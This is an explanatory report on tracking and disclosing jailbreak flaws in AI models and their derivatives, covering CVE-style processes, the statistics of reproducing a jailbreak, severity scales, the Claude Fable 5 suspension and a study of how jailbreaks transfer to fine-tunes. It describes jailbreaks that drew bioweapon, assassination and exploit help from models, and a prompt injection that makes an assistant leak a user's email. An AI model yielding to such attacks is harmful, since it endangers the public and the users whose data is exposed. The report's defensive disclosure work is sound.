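# Tracking and disclosing flaws in AI models and the models derived from them

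## What model flaws, derivative models and coordinated disclosure are

Coordinated disclosure is the software industry's practice of telling those who can fix a defect before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. AI developers and outside testers now want something similar for AI models, but disclosure is more complicated for models because people build them from other models. In July 2026 Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found that it could use conversation to bypass the safety limits of two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. The models then gave the testers instructions for making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations, as Vallance (2026) reported for the BBC in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*. Moonshot began an internal review and is in discussion with Mindgard. It can change whatever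 it runs on its own servers. But Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior), and Moonshot can neither update nor withdraw the copies. If other people had built a few hundred models and products on those copies, someone would have to work out which of them share the flaw, contact whoever runs each one, and get it fixed, preferably before the method for bypassing the limits spreads.

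### Flaws, vulnerabilities, incidents and jailbreaks

A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviors that lets an AI system violate an explicit or implicit safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has come to harm. This definition follows *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a reporting form for AI flaws designed with feedback from 49 experts at 32 organizations. Because the policy can be implicit, a model that explains nerve agents is flawed even if its developer never wrote a rule against it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had earlier defined a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope of the model's design. That definition is clearer when the developer has documented the intent and scope, but every developer now expects some jailbreaks, so on a strict reading a working jailbreak might not qualify. The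 policy-based definition avoids this problem, though people can still argue about what the implicit policy was.

One bad answer is usually not a flaw under either definition. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Users know it will miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get any message through is useful. They acknowledge that some outputs are so unacceptable to the developer that a single instance counts as a flaw.

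In this report, "vulnerability" is narrower than "flaw" and means a weakness that an attacker can exploit against the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Roughly, these mean that secrets stay secret, data and functions stay unaltered, and the system keeps running. This is close to the definition that Cattell and colleagues quote from the CVE program, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues define the word more loosely, as conditions that may lead to an incident. Explaining how to grow a pathogen may be a flaw without being a vulnerability in the narrower sense, because the model has leaked no private data and has not crashed. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that AI vendors' policies differ on which model flaws they accept as vulnerabilities.

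An incident is a real event in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a policy violation. Mindgard's tests exposed a flaw. If someone had used the same advice to prepare an attack, that would have been an incident.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The flaw is whatever in the model or its safeguards lets the jailbreak work, so a developer can block one jailbreak without fixing the flaw that another could exploit. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told the BBC that once the jailbreak worked, the model would talk about any topic, which would make it universal. A cross-model jailbreak works on several developers' models. The BBC's account doesn't show that this jailbreak is cross-model, since both Kimi models come from Moonshot.

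### How developers make one model from another

A derivative model is made from an existing model, called the base model. There are four common ways to make one.

In fine-tuning, a developer trains the base model's parameters further on new data, such as a company's past support conversations. Each round of training adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the model's outputs closer to the new examples. The model usually keeps most of its original abilities. A variant that requires less computation leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small additional set, called an adapter, so developers may share the fine-tune as a small file that works only with the base model.

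In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar answers. With fuller access, the developer can train the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word, which carry more information than the finished text. The student can be much smaller than the teacher and have a different internal design, and it need not contain any of the teacher's parameters. The developer can do this with ordinary paid access and without the teacher's weights, so models that nobody outside the company can download also have derivatives.

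Merging combines the parameters of two or more models of the same shape, usually fine-tunes of one base, and needs no training. The simplest method takes a weighted average, so models with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ produce a merged model with parameters λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, for some λ between 0 and 1. A developer might merge a fine-tune that is good at mathematics with one that is good at Japanese, hoping the result will be adequate at both. Because a merged model has at least two parents, a record of descent that includes merges is a network rather than a single chain.

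Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing each parameter less precisely. In a basic scheme, the developer picks a scale s, stores the whole number nearest to w/s in place of the parameter w, and multiplies it by s when the model runs. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which requires a rack of specialized hardware, and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a well-equipped desktop can handle. Each rounding error is small, but there are billions of them, and they change some of the model's outputs.

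People can combine these methods freely. For example, a hobbyist can merge two fine-tunes, a second person can quantize the result, and a third can upload it under a new name.

A wrapper is a product that calls someone else's model without changing its parameters and adds its own instructions, tools or filters. An example is a travel-booking assistant whose operator pays a large developer for each request. If the developer hosts the model, an update changes the wrapper's behavior the same day, possibly without the operator noticing, whereas an operator running a downloaded copy sees no change until they replace it. The model inside a wrapper may itself be a derivative, and the wrapper's customers cannot easily tell whether it is.

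### How a software vulnerability goes from report to advisory

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially built file lets an attacker take over any computer that opens it in a certain document viewer. The researcher writes a report that names the product and version, gives steps for reproducing the problem, and describes what an attacker could gain. The researcher sends the report privately to the vendor, through a security address or a bug-bounty platform, a service through which companies receive such reports and often pay for them. The vendor's staff repeat the steps and look for the cause in the code.

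Many vendors have little choice about accepting such reports. Cattell and colleagues point to US rules for medical devices and to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires software manufacturers to adopt a disclosure process. In July 2026, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, the National Security Agency, and partners in Japan, the UK and the Netherlands issued guidance on setting up disclosure programs (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

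The vulnerability then gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public serial number such as CVE-2026-109618, an example from *CVE* (Rijo, 2026). The identifier lets a vendor, a scanner maker and a hospital's IT department confirm that they are discussing the same defect. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, assigns some identifiers itself and authorizes other organizations, called CVE numbering authorities, to assign the rest, each within its own scope. For instance, a vulnerability in an Apache Software Foundation project goes first to Apache, and MITRE handles any dispute.

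While the vendor prepares a fix, everyone who knows about the vulnerability agrees not to publish it, an arrangement called an embargo. The embargo protects users only as long as no attacker finds the same defect independently, so nobody wants it to last indefinitely. The researcher can still publish before the fix is ready, which gives the vendor a reason to hurry. When a defect affects several vendors' products, or a vendor does not answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator. The best known, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, passes the report to all the affected parties and manages the publication.

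When the fix is ready, the vendor releases it with a public advisory that lists the affected versions and the version that fixes them, and the CVE record goes public. National databases then build on the record. A complete entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs, adds a standardized product name, a category for the underlying weakness, and a severity score, as Cattell and colleagues explain. The product name lets an organization compare the entry with an inventory of its own software and find out within minutes whether it is affected. The European Union's database also builds on CVE identifiers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*.

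Real cases often don't follow this order. The identifier may come early or late, and if attackers are already using the vulnerability, the vendor may publish a warning before it has a fix.

### The CVE program in late 2026

The CVE Program is large and overloaded, and its money has only ever come from the US government. It began in 1999 with 321 entries and now has more than 300,000, by Rijo's account. MITRE maintains it, and the Department of Homeland Security and CISA sponsor it, according to NIST. Its advisory board includes outsiders, and the August attendance list in the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) includes people from Microsoft, Red Hat, GitHub and Broadcom. In April 2025 the contract with MITRE nearly ran out. CISA extended it at the last minute, reportedly for 11 months, and some board members announced a nonprofit that could take over the work, as Security Boulevard's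 *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program's 'Quality Era'* (2025) recounts. In September 2026 CISA again promised to sustain the program, but it is unclear whether the law will require it to. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to write the agency's role into the annual defense bill, and by August officials were warning Congress against rules too rigid for the program to adapt.

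The more immediate problem is the volume of reports, because AI has become very good at finding bugs in software. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by November 13. Another tally, CVE.ICU, had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Both counts had already passed the year-end forecast of 96,000 that *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still quoted on November 19. According to VulnCheck, the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed at around 1.4 percent, so the extra records mostly mean more sorting for the people who decide what to patch.

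CISA responded with a white paper in September on what it calls the program's "Quality Era". Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found experts sympathetic to the paper's aims but doubtful about some of its contents. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on product identifiers, made the most pointed complaint, which was that a large and growing share of new CVE records contain no machine-readable name for the software concerned. Without that name, a record can't be quickly compared against an inventory, and someone has to read it and guess which software it refers to.

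The US government has also started a vulnerability coordination program called Gold Eagle. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the program's promises were overblown, though it might help organizations decide what to patch first. The CVE Board is running a pilot for frontier AI researchers as numbering authorities. The board's discussion concerned software vulnerabilities found with the help of AI, and the pilot operates within the existing rules, so it does not extend the catalog to flaws in the models themselves.

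### What the process presupposes

When coordinated disclosure works for software, it does so because five things are usually in place. The following sections examine whether each also holds for model flaws.

1. A defect that someone can pin down. A programming error sits in particular lines of code, and the researcher's steps either trigger it or fail to. A model can refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. Cattell and colleagues argue that an issue in a model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity, which a crash report does not.

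2. A discoverable list of the affected products. Software vendors can often say which versions contain a faulty component, although Log4j, a small logging tool buried in a vast number of other products, showed in 2021 how badly this can go. For models the list depends on lineage, the record of which models a model descends from and which descend from it. It also depends on knowing which products have a given model inside, and companies often build one in without the public knowing, as Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point out.

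3. Someone responsible for each affected item. A private notice needs an addressee with the authority to act on it. A commercial vendor normally has one. The uploader of a merged and quantized model may be a pseudonym with no contact address.

4. A fix that the responsible party can deliver. A software patch typically changes a small amount of code, and users install it. Fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining what it is for, in Cattell and colleagues' list, and for open-weight models there is the further matter of the copies already on other people's machines.

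5. A public record. Anyone who uses an affected product should be able to look up the flaw and find the product's affected status, that is, whether it is affected, not affected, fixed or still under investigation. The record has to name a version for this to mean much. Users of a hosted model often cannot see which version they are getting, and Cattell and colleagues note that once the developer has fixed the problem, nobody outside can reproduce it to check the entry.

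## Reproducing a flaw and rating how serious it is

A developer who receives a jailbreak report has to reproduce the flaw and decide how serious it is, and both are harder than for a software bug. People who run derived models depend on the result, because they can't check their own copies for a flaw that nobody can reproduce in the base model.

### Why a model failure is hard to pin down

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible continuation, and the software running it normally picks one at random, favoring the likelier ones. A different pick in the first few words can turn a refusal into an answer. Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Even at zero, a hosted model may give different outputs on different runs, because the servers process many customers' requests together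 and tiny rounding differences can change which word has the highest probability. So a tester has to estimate how often a jailbreak works, while someone testing ordinary software can often confirm a bug by seeing it happen once.

Hosted models also change without notice. Cattell and colleagues warn that updates and continuous training can make a model's behavior fluctuate from day to day. If a developer can't reproduce a flaw that a researcher saw two days earlier, the report may have been wrong or the model may have changed.

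The safeguards around a model can change too. Claude Fable 5, from the US developer Anthropic, runs with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and outputs and block them. Anthropic says the classifiers might change in response to feedback. When they block a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A tester who misses the notice will record Opus's answer as Fable's.

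Even a perfectly repeatable output may not be a failure. Cattell and colleagues compare two models to show that the same behavior can be a reportable flaw in one and not in the other. Meta published Llama 2 with an extensive model card, a document describing a model's purpose and limits. Mistral, a French developer, released its model with a sparse card, as a base for others to fine-tune and build into larger systems.

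### Judging a flaw against declared intent and scope

They propose that developers write the standard down in advance. The developer's card would state an intent, meaning what the system is for and how well it should do it, and a scope, which mainly lists the known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within the next year. In one example, the developer of a malware detector promises each large customer a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1. A customer who finds one harmless file flagged as malware has nothing to report. But a customer who finds 50 of 10,000 harmless files flagged has grounds for a report, because that is five times the promised rate.

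To open a case, a researcher would submit at least one sample input and the output that the system should not have produced. The vendor would check whether the samples support the report, then decide whether the behavior violates the card. It could reject the report because the samples don't show what the researcher says, because the behavior is out of scope, or because the researcher picked unrepresentative samples. The researcher could then appeal to an independent panel, which could ask the vendor for confidential test data, examine it privately, and recognize the flaw over the vendor's objection. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that this is very different from how vendors issue CVE identifiers for their own products. They argue that the vendor of a hosted model shouldn't be the only judge of a problem, since it is often the only party able to verify it.

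They also want the reporting system to keep the samples and rerun them periodically, since a flaw fixed in one version can return in the next.

The card should cover the whole system as well as the model. A language model's card might state that the model can produce hate speech, while the card for a chatbot built on it says that a filter blocks such output. Hate speech is then a flaw in the chatbot but a documented limitation of the bare model. This distinction is sensible, but it means that if someone builds a second product on the same model, leaves out the filter and promises nothing, its users may see the same output and have no flaw to report.

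A developer can avoid reports by promising little. One of the template scope statements from Cattell and colleagues describes a language model with no protections and puts prompt injections (instructions hidden in the material a model reads) out of scope. To address this problem, they propose a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people adopt it, whether or not the developer planned for it. They leave the threshold open, as either a share of users or a number of deployments, but nobody has a reliable count of either for an open-weight model. The policy-based definition of a flaw catches some of these cases, but it reopens the argument over implicit policies that a card is supposed to settle.

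Cattell tried parts of the process in August 2024 at DEF CON, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* describes the convention's second Generative Red Team, a public event for attacking AI models, as a test of the proposal. It explains that the paper had left out the drawbacks mostly because nobody had tried the process yet. Participants attacked OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from OLMo's own safety program decided which reports called for a change to the model's documentation and paid bounties for them. So outsiders can write reports that a developer will judge against its documentation and act on. But this developer had volunteered, anyone could obtain the model, and changing a document costs much less than retraining. The trial is therefore weak evidence about cases where a developer doesn't want to admit a flaw,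 which are the cases the independent panel exists for.

### What a usable report records

Whatever the standard, a second tester must be able to repeat the test. That requires more detail than a screenshot of a bad answer provides, and most of this detail can't be recovered a month later, though it is easy to save during the test.

- The exact product and version, with the date. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have very different safeguards, so naming the underlying model is not enough. For a downloaded model, the tester should identify the exact file, including any quantization.
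- The access route. A developer's own app, its programming interface, a cloud company's resale of the same model and a downloaded copy can each come with different filters.
- The settings, such as temperature, the limit on output length, and any tools the model could use.
- The system prompt, which is the standing set of instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's first message. In a consumer app the tester usually can't see it, and should record that.
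- The number of attempts as well as the number of successes, and whether the attempts repeated one prompt or varied it.
- The scoring rule, meaning who or what judged the outputs and by what standard.

People often leave out the scoring rule, which can change the result more than anything else on the list. A lenient rule counts any output that isn't a refusal as a success, while a strict rule counts only outputs that are correct and detailed enough to help someone do harm. Jailbroken models often produce confident nonsense, so the same hundred outputs might have an attack success rate of 60 percent under the lenient rule and 5 percent under the strict one. This is partly why published success rates differ for the same jailbreak on the same model.

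A tester also needs to know what the model does without the jailbreak. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, starts its jailbreak benchmark by giving the model 1,200 ordinary prompts from twelve categories of risk, as a user with no hostile intent might send them. Without this baseline, a tester can credit a jailbreak with answers that the model would have given anyway.

### What it takes to call a model "not affected"

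If a tester tries a jailbreak 20 times on a derivative model and gets 20 refusals, the model may still be affected, because a jailbreak that works only some of the time can fail 20 times in a row. If it works with probability p on each attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest success rate that n failures don't rule out at 95 percent confidence. This is about 14 percent for 20 attempts and about 1.7 percent for 179. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same figures and is easier to remember.

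Attackers can also try more than once. The last column below gives the chance of at least one success in 50 tries if the true rate equals the upper bound.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Attacker's chance of a success in 50 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | over 99% |
| 59 | 5% | 92% |
| 179 | 1.7% | 57% |
| 299 | 1% | 39% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5% |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from a low rate that a patient attacker could still exploit. Although one genuine success is enough to call a model affected, a tester can't prove that a model is unaffected by failing repeatedly. It would be more honest to record the test itself, for instance that a tester made 179 attempts on this version with these settings and had no successes. Better still, the record's maintainer could decide in advance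 what success rate is tolerable for the kind of harm involved, and calculate the number of attempts from that. For help with a chemical weapon, the tolerable rate is presumably very low, so the test would need many attempts.

The same arithmetic applies to checking a fix. If a jailbreak works 5 percent of the time and an update has no effect on it, a tester who makes 20 attempts after the update has a 36 percent chance of seeing no successes, and could wrongly conclude that the problem is solved.

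These figures also assume that the attempts are independent and the scoring is correct, and neither assumption is safe in practice. With the temperature at zero, 179 repetitions of one prompt may produce nearly identical outputs, so the tester learns little more than from the first. If the scoring method misses half of the real successes, the 1.7 percent bound becomes about 3.3 percent. The test also covers only the prompts the tester used. An attacker who knows that a jailbreak works on the base model will adjust the wording until it works on the derivative, and the success rate of the unadjusted version doesn't measure how hard that is.

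FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, instead measures how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its tests of four leading models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Less than a week later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had drawn help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so the two accounts don't reflect a dispute between rival laboratories. A model can hold in one test and fail in another, but when testers report a price, readers can at least judge how hard they tried.

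### Why the software severity score fits badly

Once a jailbreak is reproducible, the developer has to decide how urgently to respond. Software teams usually start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which an analyst answers fixed questions about a vulnerability: whether an attacker can reach it over a network, how difficult the attack is, whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to do something first, and how badly the attack damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or higher is rated critical. Log4Shell, the 2021 vulnerability in the logging tool Log4j, scored 10 because an attacker could use it over the internet, without an account, to run their own code on the victim's machine.

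If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, an analyst who follows the rules strictly has to enter "none" for all three kinds of damage, and the formula returns zero. CVSS works better when a model has access to something valuable. For example, if an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an AI assistant obeys them by sending out its user's email, the analyst can score the leak as an ordinary loss of confidentiality.

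CVSS also has no entry for how often an attack succeeds, or for how many different tasks the same method works on. Its base score leaves out what an attacker could do by other means. That makes sense for a break-in to a particular computer, but the seriousness of a jailbreak depends mostly on how much it adds to what the attacker could already do, since help that any textbook or search engine offers adds little danger. In June 2026, a disagreement about this comparison contributed to one of the most capable AI models being taken offline.

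### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners who use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Their report reached the US government, which on June 12 imposed an export control order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

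Accounts of those three days differ. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that reports came from researchers at Amazon and several other companies. By its account, the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The administration attributed the report to a highly credible partner. CNAS published its account on June 26, while the two sides were still negotiating, and described the jailbreak's severity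 as contested.

Anthropic's staff gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, could spot the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic therefore argued that the jailbreak had only unlocked requests within a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

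Weaker models matched the outputs in Amazon's report, which is good evidence that those outputs gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon's researchers showed what it produced in only a few cases. The same method might have found harder vulnerabilities in other code. A few unimpressive results can't rule that out, just as 20 refusals can't rule out a jailbreak that works 10 percent of the time.

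Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the reported behavior, and says it blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

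Everyone involved was arguing about severity without an agreed way to measure it. Anthropic thought that a narrow jailbreak that gave attackers no special benefit could not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The government had not published a standard for when it would step in, so outsiders could not check whether this case met one. A shared scale might not have prevented the order, because the two sides also seem to have disagreed about how quickly Anthropic should act, but it would at least have let them focus the argument on how much capability the jailbreak added.

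### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the assessor judges | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Common tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, with severe consequences if misused |
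| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort needed to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

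Capability gain is how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak might therefore be easy for anyone to use and still give an experienced hacker nothing new. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because sorting good answers from bad ones takes the expertise that the model was supposed to provide.

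The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy and well known it is.

Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons why they might raise it: the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous in itself, such as a serious new vulnerability in widely used software; the developer has no fix in sight; or the jailbreak combines with other open findings into something worse. Assessors need this discretion because adding the scores has odd effects. A modest gain that is broad, easy and public can total as much as an expert-level gain that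 is narrow, difficult and secret, even though most people would worry about the two for very different reasons.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with the Log4Shell vulnerability. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to discover Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. The same result today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore zero.

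A CJS level therefore needs a date, much as an affected status needs a version. Levels can also rise. A technique that scored zero on discoverability while its finder kept it private gets the full score once it is on social media. A jailbreak's level could be out of date within months, whereas a software record can keep the same CVSS base score for years.

### Rival scales and the Frontier Model Forum's framework

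CNAS also proposes four axes. Its universality is close to Anthropic's breadth, its "unlocks" (how dangerous the elicited content is, and whether people could get it elsewhere) to capability gain, and its diffusion to discoverability. The fourth, depth, differs from Anthropic's axes and seems worth recording. It describes whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a whole conversation, or a long task that the model carries out on its own. Citing Fable 5's model card, CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute built a single-exchange jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic says that no tester has found a universal jailbreak for the model. Both statements can be true, but a reader who knew only the second would think the safeguards were stronger than a reader who knew both.

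The bug-bounty program 0DIN offers another measure that Anthropic's axes lack. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score that rises with the number of models and vendors a jailbreak affects, which it calls the blast radius. This number is clearly relevant to flaws that spread to derivatives. It also reveals a problem with measuring capability gain against other available tools. Suppose one jailbreak works on ten comparable models. If each developer counts the other nine as existing tools, each can conclude that its own model adds nothing, and all ten record a CJS-0, even though 0DIN's measure would rank the jailbreak among the most serious.

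In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), in Tom's Hardware, describes it as a CVSS-style rating that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match the first three of Anthropic's axes, so the industry seems to be converging on one approach. The Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit, and its publication *The AI Security Landscape* lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. With their backing, a framework could quickly become the working standard for the largest US developers. But neither Moonshot nor any other Chinese developer is a member, although many of the models people download and modify come from China.

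### Who does the grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but object to who would apply it. Developers now grade the jailbreaks in their own models, often by rubrics they don't publish. One developer might put a finding in its top category while another considers it minor. Developers also like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to understate failures. Gleave's organization tests models for several leading developers before release, but he and Barton-Cooper write that the developers still dispute its severity ratings and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

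The design of the CJS scale only partly addresses this. Nobody can lower a level after it is calculated, but the developer may still choose the scores that go into the calculation, and a zero for capability gain decides the rating by itself. In the Amazon case, for example, the jailbreak would presumably rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's account of the facts. That rating may well be right, but it favors Anthropic, which drafted the scale in the weeks after the dispute and ran the comparison tests.

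Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics in enough detail for a domain expert to apply them, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so. Cattell and colleagues proposed a similar adjudication panel two years earlier, but it would decide whether something is a flaw at all. CNAS would give the job to the government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, test it on other developers' models and rate it. Officials could demand evidence that a private assessor might never see. But the government can also misjudge severity, and in June it acted before anyone outside could examine its reasoning. Independent appeals with published results seem to be the better starting point, because they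 would expose bad grading by either developers or the government.

The CJS scale, as drafted, also covers only cyberattacks, so it can't be used to rate the jailbreak Mindgard found in the Kimi models, which produced advice on bioweapons and assassinations. An assessor can safely check a hacking jailbreak against scanners and other models in an afternoon. For a bioweapons jailbreak, the assessor would have to compare the advice with what a person could learn from books, colleagues and practice, and nobody can safely test it all the way to a finished weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for developers to coordinate on severity standards for the other catastrophic risks as well.

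### Whether one score can serve a hosted model and its derivatives

If the scale were extended beyond hacking, the same jailbreak could easily be rated a level or two higher on a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.6 than on the version Moonshot hosts. The weights are identical, so the potential capability gain is about the same. But on its own servers, Moonshot can make the jailbreak harder to use by adding a classifier, watching for repeated attempts and closing accounts. A downloaded copy may have none of these defenses, and an attacker who downloads the model can try the jailbreak thousands of times in private. Nobody can push a fix to the copies either, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for raising a level.

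The same jailbreak can be more or less serious in other derivatives. It might work on a small student model distilled from Kimi but produce useless advice, so the capability gain would be close to zero. A version fine-tuned on hacking techniques might give better advice than the original. If an uploader has deliberately trained a copy to answer everything, there is no safeguard left to bypass and, by the standard of Cattell and colleagues, perhaps no flaw to report. Attackers can also use that copy, so the next assessor who rates a jailbreak of the hosted model has to compare the jailbreak with what the unguarded copy already offers, and the capability gain falls. The flaw in the hosted model would then get a lower priority because of a copy that nobody can fix, even though Moonshot could fix the hosted model.

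Software security has a milder form of this problem. CVSS lets each organization adjust the base score to its own circumstances, so a hospital can treat a vulnerability as more urgent than a school does. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons for jailbreak scoring in CVSS and two newer systems. One is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to use a vulnerability in the next 30 days. The other is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which replaces the universal score with separate decision trees for suppliers, users and coordinators. This last system seems the closest fit for jailbreaks. People could share one description of a jailbreak and one set of test results on the base model, and each derivative or product would carry its own dated severity level. The drawback is that somebody would have to test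 every derivative, with a few hundred attempts each, unless the base model's result is a good guide to the results for its descendants.

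## Testing whether a flaw passes to fine-tunes, distilled models and wrappers

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that assuming a base model's jailbreak also works on its derivatives is a reasonable first guess for fine-tunes but a poor one for most other derivatives. A derivative can keep the original's flaw, lose it, or gain a new one that nobody would find by testing the original. One test of the base model is therefore not enough for a coordinator to mark every descendant as affected.

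### Attacks prepared on a base model and tried on its fine-tunes

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of fine-tunes in *One Leak Away*. They fine-tuned eight released chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters and from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families, separately on each of five ordinary datasets of general instructions, programming and school mathematics. They then used an automated method, without access to the fine-tunes, to search for prompts that would make each original model answer 100 harmful requests. They tried those prompts on the 40 fine-tunes and used another language model to judge the answers.

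The paper's own method was designed to find prompts that carry over from a base model to its fine-tunes, and was tuned on other fine-tunes of the same base. Its average success rate on a base model's five fine-tunes ranged from 62.6 percent for Llama 2 13B to 89 percent for DeepSeek 7B. Older methods that aim only to break the base model did worse and varied far more. One ranged from 9 to 40 percent across the eight bases, and another from 3 to 79 percent. A jailbreak that a researcher happens to find on a base model is probably more like the prompts these older methods produce, since nobody has tuned it to carry over.

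The published transfer rates are in one respect too low for disclosure purposes. Tan and colleagues count a success only if a prompt works on both the base model and the fine-tune, and they divide by all 100 requests, so a prompt that never worked on the base model counts as a failure to transfer. Someone tracking a flaw needs to know what share of the jailbreaks that work on the base model still work after fine-tuning. That share is at least as high as the published rates.

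Other kinds of training made a modest difference. When the researchers fine-tuned with adapters, their prompts succeeded 66 to 85 percent of the time. When they followed the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers people prefer, the range was 54 to 76 percent, compared with 62 to 83 percent for the same fine-tunes without it. Adding harmful requests and matching refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered the average success rate by 3 to 16 percentage points on four of the base models.

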